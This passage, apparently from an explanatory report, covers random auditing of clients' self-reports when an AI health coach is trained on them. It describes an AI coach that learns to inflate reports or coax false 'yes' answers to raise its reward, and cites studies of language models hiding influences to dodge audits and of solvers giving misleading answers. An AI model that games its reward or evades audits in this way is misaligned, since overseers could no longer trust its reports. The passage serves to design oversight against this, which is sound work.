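Economists, by contrast, have mostly valued audits because the prospect of one discourages lying. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) cites Townsend (1979), who studied loans in which the lender must pay to verify the borrower's return, and Border and Sobel (1987), who chose payments and audit probabilities together to stop people from under-reporting their wealth.

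Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, give a simple version of the arithmetic. Someone who lies gains a payment but risks a penalty, so lying is worth

payment − (audit probability × penalty)

Suppose an insurer gives clients $20 for each week in which they report taking their medicine, and nothing otherwise. To remove the gain from a false claim, it would have to check this many claims:

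| What a client loses if caught | Share of claims to check |
|---|---|
| The $20 | 100% |
| $40 | 50% |
| $100 | 20% |
| $1,000 | 2% |

An insurer whose only penalty is taking back the $20 has to check every claim, and one that audits only one claim in 50 would need a larger penalty than any health programme should impose. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) reduces the number of checks by paying people something even when they admit failure. If the insurer paid $10 to clients who reported missing doses, it would have to check only half of the $20 claims, with no penalty beyond losing the whole payment. The drawback is that it would be paying people who hadn't taken their medicine. The rule also guarantees that honest people never lose out, but only if the check is perfect. If a faulty bottle cap failed to record a dose, a client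 who truthfully reported taking it would lose the payment.

These calculations fit the coach better than the client. With one audit in 50, the corrected training label for a false "yes" is 1 if it is unaudited and −49 if it is audited. An audit therefore lowers the label by 50, and a 1-in-50 chance of that cancels the gain of 1, so on average the coach gains nothing by producing false yeses. This holds at any audit rate because the weighting raises the penalty as audits become rarer. Rare audits make training noisier but don't restore the incentive, provided they are random and sample the current version of the coach.

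The choice of which answers to check also creates incentives. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models how much each part of a question had influenced their answer, then tested some of these claims by changing that part. When the parts a model called important were more likely to be audited, the model could avoid scrutiny by calling nothing important. When the payoffs were spelled out, the models switched almost completely between hiding influences and reporting them truthfully, depending on the audit rule. Choosing a small share of audits without regard to the model's report was enough to make honesty the better choice.

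Checking only "yes" answers would invite similar evasion. A client who dislikes breath tests could say "no" after a smoke-free day, which lowers *s*. If the software counts answers such as "sort of" as successes but never sends them for a check, a coach could learn to draw them out. Checking "yes" answers more often is still reasonable, as long as every check-in has some chance of an audit.

Auditors also respond to incentives. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a solver that may give a misleading answer and an auditor that gives up some reward to check. At equilibrium, the share of answers the auditor checks equals the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by its loss if caught. Doubling the penalty halves the checking and leaves the solver's honesty unchanged, because the auditor finds less to catch and checks less often. Agarwal and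 colleagues adjusted both sets of rewards during training, which cut false claims in a programming task by up to 52%. A coaching team may also be tempted to check less after a few quarters in which audits find no problems, so it should commit to an audit budget in advance.

### How clients respond to being checked

Psychologists have tested whether people answer more honestly when they expect a check. In *The Bogus Pipeline*, Jones and Sigall (1971) proposed connecting people to an impressive machine and convincing them, falsely, that it can detect their true attitudes. Evans, Hansen and Mittelmark (1977) adapted the idea for smoking and found that schoolchildren who learned that a saliva test could reveal nicotine reported more smoking than children who hadn't learned this. Roese and Jamieson (1993) pooled two decades of these experiments in *Twenty Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* and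 found that the procedure makes answers less flattering.

A real test may do less to encourage honest reports if nobody tells people their results. The women in VOICE gave blood and swab samples, and most of those who weren't using the products still said they were. After the trial, van der Straten and colleagues showed 127 of the women their own drug results (*Disclosure of pharmacokinetic drug results to understand nonadherence*, 2015). This seemed to make the women more willing to talk openly about not using the products, and some suggested that future trials should share results with participants during the trial.

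A different problem arises when clients know the date of a check in advance, because they may adhere better just before it. Cramer, Scheyer and Mattson (1990), in *Compliance Declines Between Clinic Visits*, put electronic caps on the pill bottles of people with epilepsy. Patients took 88% of their doses in the five days before a visit and 67% a month after it, so a blood test at the visit would have reflected the higher rate.

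The same applies to honesty. Suppose the March coach's clients learn before they answer that a check is coming, and *f* drops to 0.10 for those check-ins while staying at 0.50 for the rest. The corrected rate is then (0.68 − 0.10)/0.85, or 68%, which matches the reported rate, so the audits have removed none of the inflation.

No experiments seem to have tested whether random checks damage people's trust in an AI coach. They could, since some clients like a coach precisely because nobody is watching. Much probably depends on what happens after a failed check. A team could truthfully tell clients that it is testing the coach, and that no result will affect their care, their payments or how the coach talks to them. This would remove most of the financial deterrent, but the correction depends more on accurate measurements than on deterrence.

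### A procedure for a coach that keeps learning

A team could put these pieces together as follows:

1. Release the coach in numbered versions, and freeze each one for a set period such as a month. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, recommend saving every policy update with the data behind it and the code that produced it.
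2. Draw audits at random from all of a version's scheduled check-ins, including those that clients ignored. Where the device allows, choose them after the conversation has ended.
3. Divide the audits at random into a training set and a held-back set. Use the first to correct the coach's rewards, and never train the coach or its reward model on the second.
4. Every week, compare reports with measurements in the held-back set.
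5. If the gap widens beyond a limit set in advance, stop updating and return to the last version that passed.

Holding some audits back from training requires more audits in total, since the 230 per version have to come from the held-back set. But a coach that trains on every audit may learn to do well on those particular cases, and the team would have no unused audits left to test it with.

The weekly comparison can work with far fewer audits, because it only has to catch large changes. With the January coach, 23 random audits should contain about two false yeses and zero or one false no. If the team raises an alarm whenever false yeses outnumber false noes by at least five, it would get a false alarm in about 5% of weeks, or two or three times a year. With the March coach, the alarm would sound in about 80% of weeks. A smaller rise in *f*, to 0.30, would trigger it in about one week in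 five, so the team should also add up the results each month.

The cause of an alarm should be investigated before anyone blames the coach. The gap between reported and true adherence equals (1 − *p*)*f* − *p*(1 − *s*), so it also widens when fewer clients walk, even if they report as honestly as before. Separate estimates of *s* and *f* would show whether clients are reporting less honestly or just walking less.

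The Oralytics and MiWaves software already sorted problems by severity, emailed the developers about serious ones and switched to backup procedures. If an update failed or its data looked corrupt, the algorithm kept running without that update. The software caught memory failures, database timeouts and lost connections, but it didn't test whether participants' answers were true. A widening gap between self-reports and the occasional checks could also trigger an alert. That alert would need a different backup procedure, because pausing updates would leave in use a coach that had already learned to inflate reports.

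A team that keeps the best of many versions also needs to check the chosen version again. With 230 audits, a version's estimated adherence has a standard error of two to three points, so among 20 equally good versions, the one with the highest estimate would appear at least four points better than it is. A new set of audits, drawn after the choice, would remove that bias.

### When the device can be fooled

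Suppose 200 of the March coach's clients complete an audit with a borrowed step counter. Of the 120 who didn't walk, 60 said they had. If half of those 60 also gave their step counter to someone who was going for a walk, the devices would record walks for 110 clients, including the 80 who did walk. The team would estimate adherence at 55% instead of 40% and prefer this coach to the January one. More audits with the same device would make the team more confident in the wrong estimate.

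The people most likely to fool the device are those who have given a false answer and want to back it up. If the coach's wording makes clients more anxious to appear successful, it can raise both *f* and the rate of faked measurements, so the gap between reports and measurements may barely change. In this example the gap is 13 points instead of 28. If two-thirds of the 60 fooled the device, the gap would be 8 points, almost the same as in January, and an alarm based on it would not go off.

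A second, stricter check on a small share of the audits would limit the damage. Staff could watch a breath test by video, or test blood for a medicine after an electronic bottle cap has logged the doses. The two checks must fail in different ways, since a client who lends out a step counter can also lend out a phone. For walking, few affordable checks meet that condition. The team may have to rely instead on outcomes such as weight or blood sugar, which are harder to fake but take months to change and depend on much besides walking.
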